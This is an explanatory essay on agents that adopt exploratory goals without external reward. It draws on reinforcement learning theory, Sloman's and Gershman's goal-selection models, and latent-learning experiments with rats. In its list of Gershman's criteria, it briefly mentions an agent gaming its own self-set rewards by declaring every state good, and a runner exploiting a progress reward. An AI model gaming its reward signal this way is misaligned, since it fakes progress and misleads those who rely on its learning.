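# Goals set by opportunity instead of reward: how agents can adopt exploratory goals and learn from failing at them

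## Rewards, goals and opportunities

An exploratory goal is one that an agent pursues even though reaching it has no value for any assigned task. An agent is any system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a robot or a program built on a language model. Most research on artificial agents is about how to learn a given task, whereas research on exploratory goals is about what an agent could do when it has no task, or none that matters, and whether it would be more capable afterwards. The subject draws on robotics, the psychology of play and curiosity, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score.

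An example helps distinguish rewards, goals and opportunities. A robot arm with a camera stands at a table that holds a ball, a cup and a small chest with one drawer, which is slightly open. The robot's owner has gone out and assigned it nothing for the next hour. The robot could do many things with these objects, but nobody needs any of them done.

### How a reward-driven agent learns

Suppose the owner did leave the robot the task of getting the ball into the cup. The *state* is the arrangement of things at one moment, such as where the ball and the gripper are and how far the drawer is open. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as closing the gripper. After each action, the robot receives a *reward*, a single number that here is 1 when the ball lands in the cup and 0 at every other step. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing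 this rule. The robot tries different actions without being shown the right ones, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy toward those that led to more reward.

What the algorithm tries to increase is the expected return, the total of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the next action, r₂ is the reward after that, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a gripper beside the ball has three actions left: close, carry and release. If all three always work, this state is worth 0.9² = 0.81. If the grip slips half the time and the trial then ends, the state is worth 0.405.

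Learning is slow when rewards are this rare, so many systems also learn to predict the return. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes how a rise in this prediction acts as a reward itself. When the robot grips the ball successfully, the predicted return rises from 0.405 to 0.9, so the algorithm can reinforce the grasping movement immediately, before the ball is near the cup.

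Without a task, every reward in the coming hour is 0, so every policy has the same expected return for that hour, whether the robot opens the drawer or waves its arm about. If each movement carries a small penalty for electricity and wear, say −0.01, standing still has the highest expected return.

Practice now could earn reward later, when the owner comes back with a task. But at one action per second the owner's return is 3,600 steps away, and a reward at that distance has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁶⁵ with γ = 0.9 and about 0.027 with γ = 0.999. The larger weight might be enough to matter, but the robot would then need to predict which tasks are coming and which practice would help with them. A robot that has barely touched a drawer has little basis for predicting either.

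### What a goal adds to a reward

A reward is a number the agent receives as a measure of how good an outcome is. A goal is a description of something to achieve, with a test of whether the agent has achieved it. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, write a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact description of the goal, such as a set of coordinates, an image or a sentence, and R is a function that measures progress toward it. For the goal "ball in the drawer", z could be those four words, and R could be a routine that outputs 1 when the camera image shows the ball inside the drawer and 0 otherwise.

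Such a description leaves out most of the world, including where the cup is, because it makes no difference to this goal. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, therefore define a goal as a set of equivalent world states that an agent, in a certain situation, desires to bring about by its own action. Their definition excludes a sunny day, which the agent cannot bring about. It also excludes "get more reward", because nothing would count as having finished. Barto similarly distinguishes a search for a particular web site, which ends when the site is found, from a search for the best-tasting wine, which continues, at least in principle, until the searcher has tried every wine.

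Rolf and Asada also separate goals from affordances, a term from psychology for what an agent could do with the things around it. A drawer affords putting things away even if nobody wants to, whereas a goal includes the desire to do so. From here on, "opportunity" means a feature of the present situation that makes something possible to try now. Opportunities are more momentary than affordances, and an example is the drawer being open while the ball is within reach.

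Colas and colleagues also call R a "goal-conditioned reward function", and a learning algorithm can use its output like any other reward. This term can be confusing, because the goal is said to earn nothing, yet R's output changes from 0 to 1 when the ball drops into the drawer. That output is used to evaluate the attempt. It need not have been the reason for making the attempt, and no assigned task depends on it. Rolf and Asada would probably still object, because they hold that goals are abstractions of an underlying system of rewards or values, and that reaching a goal always has some value to the agent.

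Other researchers treat reward as dependent on goals. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, define reward as a signal that measures performance relative to the current goal. They give the example of two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other racing a slalom. The skiers attend to different parts of the scene and consider different moves, and an event that feels like success to one means little to the other. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) similarly argues that animals typically have no true reward function to discover, because what counts as rewarding depends on their current goal.

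Whether rewards can express every goal is also a mathematical question. The reward hypothesis holds that maximising an expected sum of rewards covers everything people mean by goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out the conditions under which this is true. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) explains that if goals amount to preferences between outcomes, a reward function that depends only on the current situation can capture them exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. The completeness axiom, for instance, requires that any two experiences can be ranked, even a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Some purposes violate such axioms, and researchers still seem to be working out how to write goals down. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), for example, separates the form of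 a goal representation from its meaning. A reward function can express the goal "ball in the drawer" perfectly well, but why a robot would adopt that goal remains an open question.

### Policies that take a goal as input

An ordinary policy chooses an action based on the state alone, while a goal-conditioned policy also takes in the current goal. With the ball in the gripper, the same policy moves the arm toward the cup or the drawer, depending on the goal. Colas and colleagues define a skill as a goal combined with a policy for reaching it, so one trained goal-conditioned policy provides a repertoire of skills, one for each goal it can handle.

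Robots of this kind are now ordinary. *Spatially Prompted Visual Trajectory Prediction for Egocentric Manipulation* (2026) lists the usual ways to specify the task: an identifier, an image of the desired result, or an instruction in words. Generalist robot policies, particularly vision-language-action models, take the instruction in words. In *RA-VLA* (2026), for example, the policy has the form

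A = π(V, L, s)

where V is what the cameras see, L is the instruction, s is the robot's reading of its own joints and gripper, and A is a short sequence of upcoming movements. Training consists of imitating expert demonstrations, so no reward enters at all. The tabletop robot could well run on such a policy, and would then accept "put the ball in the drawer" from its owner. With the owner out, L is blank. In the usual arrangement people supply the goals; Colas and colleagues reserve the word *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate their own goals and learn to master them.

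### Motivation without an outside payoff

Psychologists call motivation extrinsic when someone acts for a separate payoff, and intrinsic when they act for the sake of the activity itself. The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two students doing the same mathematics homework, one because they find it interesting and the other to get a good grade.

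Intrinsic *reward* is a narrower idea than intrinsic motivation. It is a number that the agent computes for itself, based on novelty or improvement, for example, and feeds to its own learning algorithm. This is the standard way to give a machine something like intrinsic motivation. Barto explains that it is attractive because the algorithm works the same way wherever the reward signal comes from, so the designer only has to add a new source of signals. But a mechanism that installs goals directly, without scoring them first, would also make an agent act without external reward, so equating intrinsic motivation with intrinsic reward needs an argument.

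The border between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is blurry. An animal's brain generates all of its reward signals, including those for food, so intrinsic rewards can't be defined as the ones that come from inside. Curiosity also usually needs an outside object to trigger it. Barto concludes that there is a continuum from behaviour directly linked to survival and reproduction to behaviour whose link to them is long and uncertain. Molinaro and Collins also arrive at a spectrum, and give the example of an amateur painter who enjoys painting but also wants a beautiful painting at the end. For the tabletop robot, a cruder rule is enough, which counts a reward as extrinsic if it belongs to a task the owner assigned.

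The idea that behaviour in idle time has its own motivation goes back to the psychologist Robert White. The drive theories of his time, especially Clark Hull's, traced behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, or to things an animal had learned to associate with satisfying them. Deci and Ryan (2000) recall that these theories had no good account of curious exploration or vigorous play. One fix was to add drives for exploring, handling objects and so on. In *Motivation reconsidered*, White (1959) argued that this would stretch the notion of a drive until it lost its meaning. By Barto's account, White had three objections to treating exploration as a drive: it doesn't answer a deficit in the body's tissues; it tapers off instead of reaching a climax, as eating does; and an exploring animal often seeks more novelty, whereas a drive is supposed to make it act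 to reduce stimulation.

White proposed treating these urges as one motive, which he called effectance, directed at *competence*, meaning effective interaction with the environment. He wrote that this motive regularly occupies "the spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis", when the animal has no pressing bodily needs. The robot's free hour fits that description. White thought an animal uses such time to gain broad knowledge of what its environment makes possible and how to bring it about. Barto applies the idea to machines, where an agent that already has a stock of reusable skills can combine them to solve a new problem, while an agent without them has to start from elementary movements.

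### Three robots in a free hour

Consider three designs for the robot on the table.

The waiting robot maximises only the owner's reward. No reward is available and moving carries a small penalty, so it stands still for sixty minutes. This design has some merit, since the cup stays in one piece and the motors last longer, but the robot can do nothing at the end of the hour that it couldn't do at the start.

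The curiosity robot computes an intrinsic reward. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) defined curiosity as the desire to improve a predictor of how the environment reacts. Suppose the robot predicts where the ball will stop after a push, and its errors over four pushes are 10, 6, 4 and 3 centimetres. An earlier version of the design, which Schmidhuber (2010) dates to 1990, used the error itself as the reward, so the rewards for the four pushes would be 10, 6, 4 and 3. But some things stay unpredictable. If the ball bounces off the corner of the chest in a random direction, and the average error stays at 8 centimetres however often the robot tries, this version will keep the robot at that corner for the rest of the hour. The 1991 version rewards expected improvement instead. In the simplest reading, the rewards on the open table are 4, 2 and 1 as the error shrinks,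 the reward at the corner is about zero on average, and the robot moves on.

Schmidhuber tested the improved version on a simulated agent in a 100-state world that reacted partly at random. The agent's prediction error, counted only where there was something to predict, fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. This is good evidence about learning to predict, but the experiment did not measure whether the agent could then perform tasks better.

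The opportunity robot has a component that scans the scene for things to try. The drawer is open 6 centimetres, the ball is 4 centimetres across, and the gripper can reach both. The component turns this into a goal, "ball in the drawer", and a test that checks whether the ball is at rest inside the drawer within 30 seconds. It passes the goal to the goal-conditioned policy, which picks up the ball and lets go slightly too early. The ball hits the front of the drawer and rolls behind the cup, so the test outputs 0.

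The opportunity robot now has a record of the result it intended, the actual result, and the difference between them. The curiosity robot might have knocked the ball into the same spot with an equally large prediction error, but it could not have failed, because it had no intended result for the ball.

Setting goals by opportunity resembles some forms of intrinsic motivation. Colas and colleagues distinguish intrinsic motivations based on knowledge, which reward things like surprise or better prediction, from those based on competence, which reward an agent for achieving goals it has set itself. A competence-based robot would also aim for the drawer and miss, and it would receive an intrinsic reward when it finally succeeded. The opportunity robot differs because it adopted the goal just by noticing the open drawer, without estimating what it would gain from getting a ball into it.

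Whether this is a sensible way to build an agent depends on three questions. The first is how to build it. Something has to establish that the hour is free, find the opportunities, and choose among them, and even this table offers dozens. The second is whether the robot learns anything useful during the hour. If the owner comes back and asks for a spoon in the drawer, the opportunity robot should do better than both the waiting robot and a robot that spent the hour moving at random. Otherwise, the goals added nothing. The third is whether the robot learns more from its misses than from its hits. A ball that bounces off the front of the drawer gives some information about when to let go, but so does a ball that goes in, and it is not obvious which gives more.

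In 1959, White described a motive that fills an animal's spare time and leaves it more competent. Schmidhuber gave machines a version of this motive in 1991 by making curiosity a reward. Sloman (2009) questioned the need for reward in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, arguing that an agent's architecture can produce goals without predicting any benefit from reaching them.

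## Whether a goal needs a reward behind it

Theories of motivation commonly assume that an agent wants something because it expects to benefit from it. The benefit could be food, money or relief from pain, and a machine can represent any of these as expected reward. Sloman calls this reward-based motivation and says that not all motivation works this way. He described an alternative, architecture-based motivation, in an article for a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association. In this kind of motivation, a trigger causes a mechanism inside the agent to produce a goal, roughly as a tap below the knee produces a kick.

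One working design is enough to show that an agent can adopt a goal without a reward behind it, provided that no reward is hidden in any of the design's parts.

### Sloman's minimal design

The design has five steps:

1. The agent perceives processes around it and stores descriptions of them as beliefs.
2. Now and then, a mechanism copies one of these descriptions, with small changes, into a separate store of desires.
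3. Another mechanism selects one desire from the store, perhaps at random.
4. A planner looks for actions that would make the selected description true, and the agent carries them out.
5. The agent learns from what happens, as a side effect.

Suppose the tabletop robot saw its owner drop the ball into the cup before leaving. It stores "the ball went into the cup" as a belief. The copying mechanism replaces the cup with the drawer and adds "the ball goes into the drawer" to the store of desires, which already contains "the cup slides to the left edge". The robot randomly selects the desire about the ball and the drawer. The planner uses rough knowledge of the effects of gripping, carrying and letting go to find a sequence of actions that should put the ball in the drawer. The robot carries out the plan, but the ball hits the front of the chest, and the robot records where a ball goes when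 the gripper opens at that point. It learned this about letting go by trying to get the ball into the drawer, even though none of its stored desires was about learning.

The copying mechanism edits a description without scoring it, and the random draw gives every desire the same chance. The planner compares its predicted result with the desired one, but only to find a way to reach a goal the robot has already adopted. The belief and the desire can even have the same format. One of them counts as a desire because of how the rest of the system uses it: the planner looks for actions that would make it true.

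Sloman has the reflex produce a goal instead of an action so that the agent can reach the same goal by different means in different circumstances. A simpler machine could do without the planner and respond to an open drawer with a fixed arm movement. This would work as long as the ball and the cup stood in their usual places, but if the cup were in the way, the arm would knock it over. A planner can route the arm around the cup, and each new route is a chance for the agent to learn something.

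Psychologists rely on the same flexibility when they test whether an animal has a goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* describes an experiment in which a rat learns where to find water in a maze and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old place, that is evidence of a goal, but if it keeps going there, it is probably acting out of habit. Sloman's agent would be acting from a goal by this standard, even though a reflex gave it the goal.

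Sloman accepts that the copying mechanism must have come from somewhere, and lists evolution, a designer, earlier learning and even pathology as possible sources. But he holds that where a mechanism came from is a separate question from how it operates now. He expects evolution or a designer to provide such mechanisms because an individual that still has a lot to learn usually knows too little to estimate the long-term value of what it is trying. It therefore has to depend on mechanisms that were useful to its ancestors or that its designer thought useful.

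Sloman concedes he has not proved that evolution produced any organism of this kind. His design illustrates a possibility, which challenges the assumption that all motivation must come from expected rewards. Experiments with animals, children and machines are still needed to find out how much such an agent would learn.

### Redescribing behaviour as reward maximisation

A sceptic can answer that the robot behaves consistently, so it must be maximising something, even if nobody built that quantity in. Writing such a quantity down takes one line. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives it for any fixed policy π*:

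r(s, a, s′) = +1 if a = π*(s), and −1 otherwise

The robot gets a point for doing what it was going to do anyway and loses one for doing anything else. (The state s has to include the robot's current desire, because its movements depend on it.)

One possible defence of Sloman is that some purposes cannot be expressed as a reward. The reward hypothesis, which the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, implies the opposite, and Bowling and colleagues have studied mathematically when it holds. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. Besides completeness, they assume three axioms from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana still does so when a coin flip might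 replace either one with the same piece of chocolate. Continuity requires that some gamble between the best and the worst of three outcomes is as good as the middle one.

If a preference satisfies these four axioms, every history h has a utility u(h), and a reward follows immediately:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

The reward for a new step t is the utility that it adds to the history so far. Computing it can take a complete memory of the past, though, and standard reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest experience. For these, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t), whichever two histories they are. The utility then has the form

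u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

which is the discounted return again, except that the discount can vary from step to step. Their theorem is that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when such a reward function exists.

Some ordinary tasks fail the conditions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, no matter which. Four policies are acceptable, and if the state is just the agent's position, no Markov reward makes exactly those four better than all the others.

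They also give a smaller example, which the tabletop robot can illustrate. Suppose the robot alternates between the left and right sides of the table, and on each side it can push or lift. The owner wants it to push on one side and lift on the other, but doesn't mind which side is which. For "push left, lift right" to beat "push left, push right", lifting on the right must earn more reward than pushing there. For "lift left, push right" to beat "lift left, lift right", pushing on the right must earn more. These requirements contradict each other, so no reward can satisfy both.

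Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random tasks of this kind, 200 at a time, for small simulated environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, there were some tasks that no reward could express. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three further classes: tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

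But this seems to be the wrong defence of Sloman, because many of the failures disappear when the state includes more information. If the robot remembers what it did on the other side of the table, a reward can express the owner's push-and-lift task. Bowling and colleagues describe a similar fix for a risk-sensitive agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. With a large enough penalty on variance, the agent should choose the number it didn't receive, so that the total is always 1. It can only do this if the state includes the first number. More importantly, Sloman was describing how the robot came to have the goal "ball in the drawer", which a reward can express.

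The one-line formula fits too much. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) define an agent as something that responds rationally to a utility function, and point out that anything qualifies if the utility function can be chosen freely. A constant utility is enough, because every action maximises it. Such a description avoids false predictions only by making no substantive ones. The +1 formula has a related weakness. Writing down the reward requires already having the robot's policy, so the formula can't be used to predict what the robot will do next.

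The sceptic has shown that a reward function can describe the robot's behaviour, but that doesn't show that the robot computes a reward either. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who writes a reward function to convey a task to a learner, Bob. They suggest treating reward as the language in which Alice expresses the task, not as the task itself. *The syntax and semantics of goals* develops this comparison. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two utility functions with different numbers can represent the same preferences.

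A better test is to change the world and see what the robot does. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent only if a change in the effects of its actions would change how it acts. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares, and the cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9. If the experimenter lowers this to 0.1 and the mouse is aware of the change, it goes left. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't trying to block anything. Sloman's robot passes the test for the drawer goal if it pulls the drawer further open once it knows that the ball no longer fits.

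The same method can test whether the robot adopted its goal for a reward. Suppose the owner truthfully tells the robot that nobody will ever need the drawer again and that stacking cups will bring a large reward. A robot that adopted the drawer goal for its expected benefit should now drop it. A robot with Sloman's minimal design carries on with the drawer, because none of its components use such information to choose goals. The two robots may have moved identically until then, and the +1 formula would have fitted both perfectly.

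### Rewards from evolution or a designer

Someone who accepts all this can still argue that the reward lies in the process that designed the agent. Kenton and colleagues discuss what happens if someone rewires a thermostat's heater to cool the room. The thermostat won't adapt, so by their definition it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as one. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. Sloman's copying mechanism might be like this. The robot expects no reward from the drawer, but a designer installed the mechanism because practice tends to be useful.

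Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a computation. They separate the reward an agent learns from and the *fitness* by which an outside process judges the agent's whole life. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the life history of an agent that learns with reward function r in an environment drawn at random, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The definition does not require r* to resemble F.

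In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a unit of fitness for every time step it was not hungry. Water added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and many produced fitter agents than any reward based on fitness alone. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst while the agent was hungry. Fitness depended heavily on the size of the penalty and peaked at 0.04. Some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

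Their second experiment is closer to the robot's free hour. The grid held two boxes that the agent could open, and a closed box could contain food. An opened box stayed half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat the food in that step or lose it. In one condition the agents lived for 20,000 steps, but no food appeared until after step 10,000, so nothing they did in the first half could raise their fitness. The researchers searched 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, which made opening even an empty box relatively attractive. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes during the foodless half and started eating at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward could not start learning that boxes were worth opening until step 10,000.

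This is good evidence for the objection's claim that a process scored by payoff can produce agents that practise things with no immediate payoff. But the agent's own reward for a half-open box included no prediction of food, so the experiment also supports Sloman's distinction between a mechanism's origin and its operation. It doesn't settle whether evolution or a designer should install rewards rather than goals, because Singh and colleagues searched only among reward functions and didn't test a mechanism that copies beliefs into desires.

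The experiment also suggests that an inherited drive is likely to be useful when it reflects something that stays the same across environments. Food came in boxes in every environment, and the optimal reward reflected this. The boxes' locations varied, so each agent had to learn them. A robot's goal mechanism would similarly depend on what its designer expected to stay the same. If the owner's later tasks never involve containers, an hour spent on the drawer may be of little use.

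The benefit need not go to the individual, either. Sloman mentions parents that risk their lives to draw predators away from their young, a mechanism that benefits the animal's genes but endangers the animal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) likewise separates two levels. In the usual evolutionary picture, a terminal goal operates across generations, while instrumental goals, such as a bacterium's movement along a chemical gradient, operate within one lifetime. Saying that evolution "rewards" the bacterium for moving confuses these levels, because the bacterium will be gone by the time selection has its effect.

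Bowling and colleagues' theorem on the reward hypothesis applies whether the preferences belong to the agent or to a designer, so the mathematics doesn't settle which level is the right one. A designer who values future competence may well have preferences that some reward function represents. That function could describe why the designer built the robot a certain way, even if the robot doesn't contain it.

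### Goal choice as a reward problem

Sloman's minimal design may pick a desire at random, which seems wasteful when some goals are impossible and others too easy to teach the robot anything. An agent that chooses its goals more carefully needs some way to compare them, and a comparison looks a lot like a value. Gershman (2025) formalizes this in *Subjective functions* with two nested decision problems.

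The lower level is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, except that the agent's own goal g defines the reward:

R_g(s) = 1 if s = g, and 0 otherwise

V_g^π(s) = E[R_g(s₀) + γR_g(s₁) + γ²R_g(s₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s

V is the value of starting in state s and following policy π when the goal is g. At the upper level, an action is the choice of a goal. The state there is a pair, m = (g, ω), where ω is the internal aspects of the agent that matter for setting goals. The agent chooses goals by a meta-policy, π̃(g | m). After choosing a goal, it acts at the lower level, and its experience there changes ω. Gershman calls the upper-level value function a *subjective function* because it depends on the agent's own condition and not on an external task.

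For the tabletop robot, ω could be a list of success rates: 9 out of 10 for the ball in the cup, 3 out of 10 for the ball in the drawer, and 0 out of 10 for the cup on top of the chest. Suppose the meta-policy chooses the drawer goal and the lower level attempts it. If the attempt succeeds, the drawer's entry becomes 4 out of 11, and the meta-policy chooses again using the updated list.

In Gershman's formalism, a new goal changes what counts as rewarding. In an ordinary hierarchy of skills, an agent picks a subtask and a lower-level policy carries it out, but the same reward function applies whichever subtask the agent picks.

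In a narrow technical sense, he writes, any subjective function is as good as any other. He therefore offers five informal criteria for a good one:

- It should lead the agent to cover a broad range of goals, without cycling among a few.
- It should extend this range efficiently, by favouring goals the agent can achieve now and moving on once it has achieved them.
- It should reuse computations that the lower level already performs.
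- It should be hard to game by self-deception, since an agent that chooses its own rewards could declare every state wonderful.
- It should not depend on delicate design choices, such as whether the description of the state includes hunger.

Maximising V at the upper level fails the first of these, because the robot would choose the nearest goal it can reach and keep dropping the ball into the cup. Gershman instead proposes scoring goals by expected prediction error, which is roughly how far the outcomes are expected to exceed the agent's current estimates.

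Sloman's random draw does better on this list than one might expect. It takes little computation and has no score for the agent to inflate, which matters because rewards for progress can go wrong in surprising ways. *The syntax and semantics of goals* gives the example of a marathon runner who rewards herself for beating yesterday's time but has no penalty for getting slower. Her best strategy is to improve, slip back and improve again. A random draw will also eventually try everything on the table, as long as the copying mechanism supplies enough variety. But it is inefficient, because it is as likely to send the robot for the cup on top of the chest after fifty failed attempts as after none.

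There is a decent case for scoring goals, but it doesn't follow that the robot needs one overall reward that its goals serve. Gershman himself points out that any two-level problem of this kind can be flattened into an ordinary one-level problem by adding the goal and the agent's internal condition to the state. Sloman's robot can be flattened too. Its upper level has a constant subjective function, under which every goal is equally good. This is the same empty utility that Jørgensen and colleagues warn about.

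The advantage of having two levels is mostly computational. Suppose the table has 1,000 distinguishable arrangements, the robot has 50 possible goals, and ω takes 20 values. The flattened problem has 1,000 × 50 × 20 = 1,000,000 states. Once the robot has fixed a goal and set ω aside, it can plan over only 1,000. The drawback is that it may keep pursuing a poor goal, because it doesn't reevaluate the goal while pursuing it. Gershman notes that people do this too, and that such stubbornness can help when many goals compete for attention or rewards are sparse. People can also pursue nearly arbitrary goals efficiently. One of his examples is Bruce Masters, who held the record for the most pubs visited, at 46,495.

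The formalism is not yet a practical algorithm. Gershman leaves open which settings of his scoring rule work well and whether the approach scales to very large sets of goals. As an objection to Sloman, it shows that an agent *could* choose goals by maximising a value, and perhaps often should, but not that an agent without such a value has no goals.

### Where reward can sit

A robot reaching for the drawer looks much the same wherever the reward is, so an owner who wants to locate the reward has to interfere with the robot. The arrangements in the table can also occur together. Evolution or a designer produced all of them, and a robot that assigns scores to its goals will usually also learn from testing whether it reached them.

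| Where reward sits | How the robot works | Observable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | A mechanism produces goals and a planner pursues them, as in Sloman's minimal design. | News about what pays leaves its goals unchanged. It improves only as its knowledge of what actions do improves. |
| Only in the test that a goal was reached | Goals arise unscored, but the test's output of 1 or 0 trains the policy. | If the test wrongly outputs 1 whenever the ball touches the chest, the robot learns to bump the chest. Its choice of goals stays the same. |
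| In the choice of goals | The robot scores possible goals before adopting one, as in Gershman's upper level. | Changing what the score favours changes which goals it adopts, even if its skill at each goal stays the same. |
| In the process that built the agent | Selection or a designer favours agents whose goals tend to pay off later, as in the experiments of Singh and colleagues. | The robot practises before any payoff exists. Changing the payoff that selection uses alters later generations or versions, not the goal mechanism of the robot already on the table. |

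## What animals and children learn from goals that pay nothing

If unrewarded practice helps animals and children learn, that would be a reason to build the opportunity robot. The oldest evidence comes from rats that psychologists let explore mazes without food. More recent experiments examine what children do with an easy task when nobody needs it done.

### Mazes without food

Edward Thorndike and Clark Hull both held that an animal learns a response only if a reward accompanies or follows it, according to *The Effect of Unrewarded Exploration Upon Maze Learning in Rats* (Croake, 1963). On this view, a hungry rat that wanders through a maze with no food in it should learn nothing about the route to the far end.

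In 1929, Blodgett tested whether rats learn a maze without a reward. One group of hungry rats found food in the goal box at the end of the maze, while another group explored the maze with the goal box empty. On the seventh day, the unrewarded rats were still entering almost as many blind alleys as on the first. Blodgett then put food in their goal box, and almost immediately they made as few errors as the rats that had found food all along. Psychologists call this latent learning, which is learning that does not show in behaviour until the animal has a reason to use it.

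Tolman and Honzik ran a longer version in 1930, with three groups of hungry rats. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, another never did, and the third found it only from day 11. A textbook graph of the results, Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, covers 17 days. Errors fell steadily in the group with daily food and only slightly in the group without any. The third group performed like the group without food until it found some, made far fewer errors on day 12, and from then on seemed to make slightly fewer than the group with daily food.

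On day 11 the rats could not know about the food until they reached it, so it could first affect their choices on day 12. After one rewarded run, they did as well as rats that had needed many. They must have learned something useful during the ten days without food.

Some attempts to repeat Blodgett's result failed. Croake mentions one by Reynolds and another by Meehl and MacCorquodale, and suggests that the food may have been the reason. Both experiments used dry pellets, whereas Blodgett gave wet mash to rats that were thirsty as well as hungry. Reynolds's rats had also already been in another maze experiment. These explanations were proposed after the experiments failed, but several other researchers who followed Blodgett's procedure more closely did find latent learning.

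### The objection about hidden rewards

Even the rats that never found food improved a little. *Tell me why*, an article on episodic memory, describes getting out of the maze as a small reward for them. A follower of Hull could argue that if the experimenter lifted the rat out of the goal box after every run, each run ended with a reward, and the rat learned the route through ordinary reinforcement. On this view, the food only gave the rat a stronger reason to use the route.

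Buxton designed an experiment to prevent this. Rats spent three nights in a maze of twelve T-shaped units and ate in their home cages during the day. Buxton took them out of the maze at various points so that they would not associate the goal box with leaving. Buxton then withheld food from each rat, gave it a few bites in the goal box, and put it at the entrance. The rat had to find its way to a place where it had eaten only once, after being carried there. According to Croake, the rats that had explored the maze did better.

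Another explanation needs neither a hidden reward nor a mental map. In his dissertation, *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, Philip Jensen favours the idea that rats become satiated with blind alleys and start avoiding them. This would reduce errors even if the rats didn't know where the correct path led.

It doesn't explain an experiment by Seward, though, in which rats had to choose between two end boxes. The rats explored the maze for 30 minutes a day on three days. On the fourth day, they explored it for three more minutes and then waited elsewhere. Seward then put each rat directly into one of the boxes, which now contained food, let it eat a little and moved it to the start. Almost all the rats took the path to that box, while rats that had not explored the maze chose at chance. But when Seward removed the cues inside the end boxes for some rats and the cues outside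 them for others, both groups chose at chance.

Exploring might itself be rewarding to a rat, so these experiments don't prove that learning can happen with no reward at all. Robert Jensen reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks for *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (2006). He calls it a persistent error to say the experiments proved this unequivocally, and he also rejects the textbook claim that behavioural theories could not explain the results.

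This dispute matters less to the robot's owner than it did to Hull, because the owner wants to know whether time spent without external reward makes later tasks easier. An experiment by Haney suggests that it can. Haney's rats spent 72 hours in a maze over four nights, while a comparison group spent the nights in a rectangular runway without blind alleys. Both groups then ran the maze once a day for 18 days with food at the end. At first the explorers entered half as many blind alleys as the other rats, and they continued to enter fewer.

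### How unrewarded practice can pay off later

One way to explain latent learning is that the animal learns where its movements lead, separately from what those places are worth. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, simulate this with an algorithm that stores how often the agent can expect to visit each place. Leaving out the choice of action, the stored quantity is

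M(s, s′) = E[I(s₀ = s′) + γI(s₁ = s′) + γ²I(s₂ = s′) + …], starting from s₀ = s

where I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The value of a place is then a sum over all the places the agent may visit:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)R(s′)

Suppose a rat is two steps from the goal box and γ = 0.9. If it always walks straight there and the run then ends, M for the goal box is 0.9² = 0.81. For a second rat that starts in the same place but ends half of its runs in a blind alley, M is 0.405. Without food, R is 0 everywhere and both rats seem to have learned nothing. If food worth 5 appears in the goal box, the values at the starting point become 4.05 and about 2.03 as soon as the rats learn one new value, R for the goal box.

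So M depends on what the agent did while exploring, and some kinds of practice should help more than others. Menezes and colleagues gave simulated agents 50 trials without reward and then 50 with it. Agents whose unrewarded trials ended at the future reward location learned faster afterwards than agents that had explored at random, practised reaching the wrong place, or not practised at all. Part of this advantage may arise because the researchers made agents with a fixed end point replay the experience of staying there, to imitate the time real rats spend confined in a goal box.

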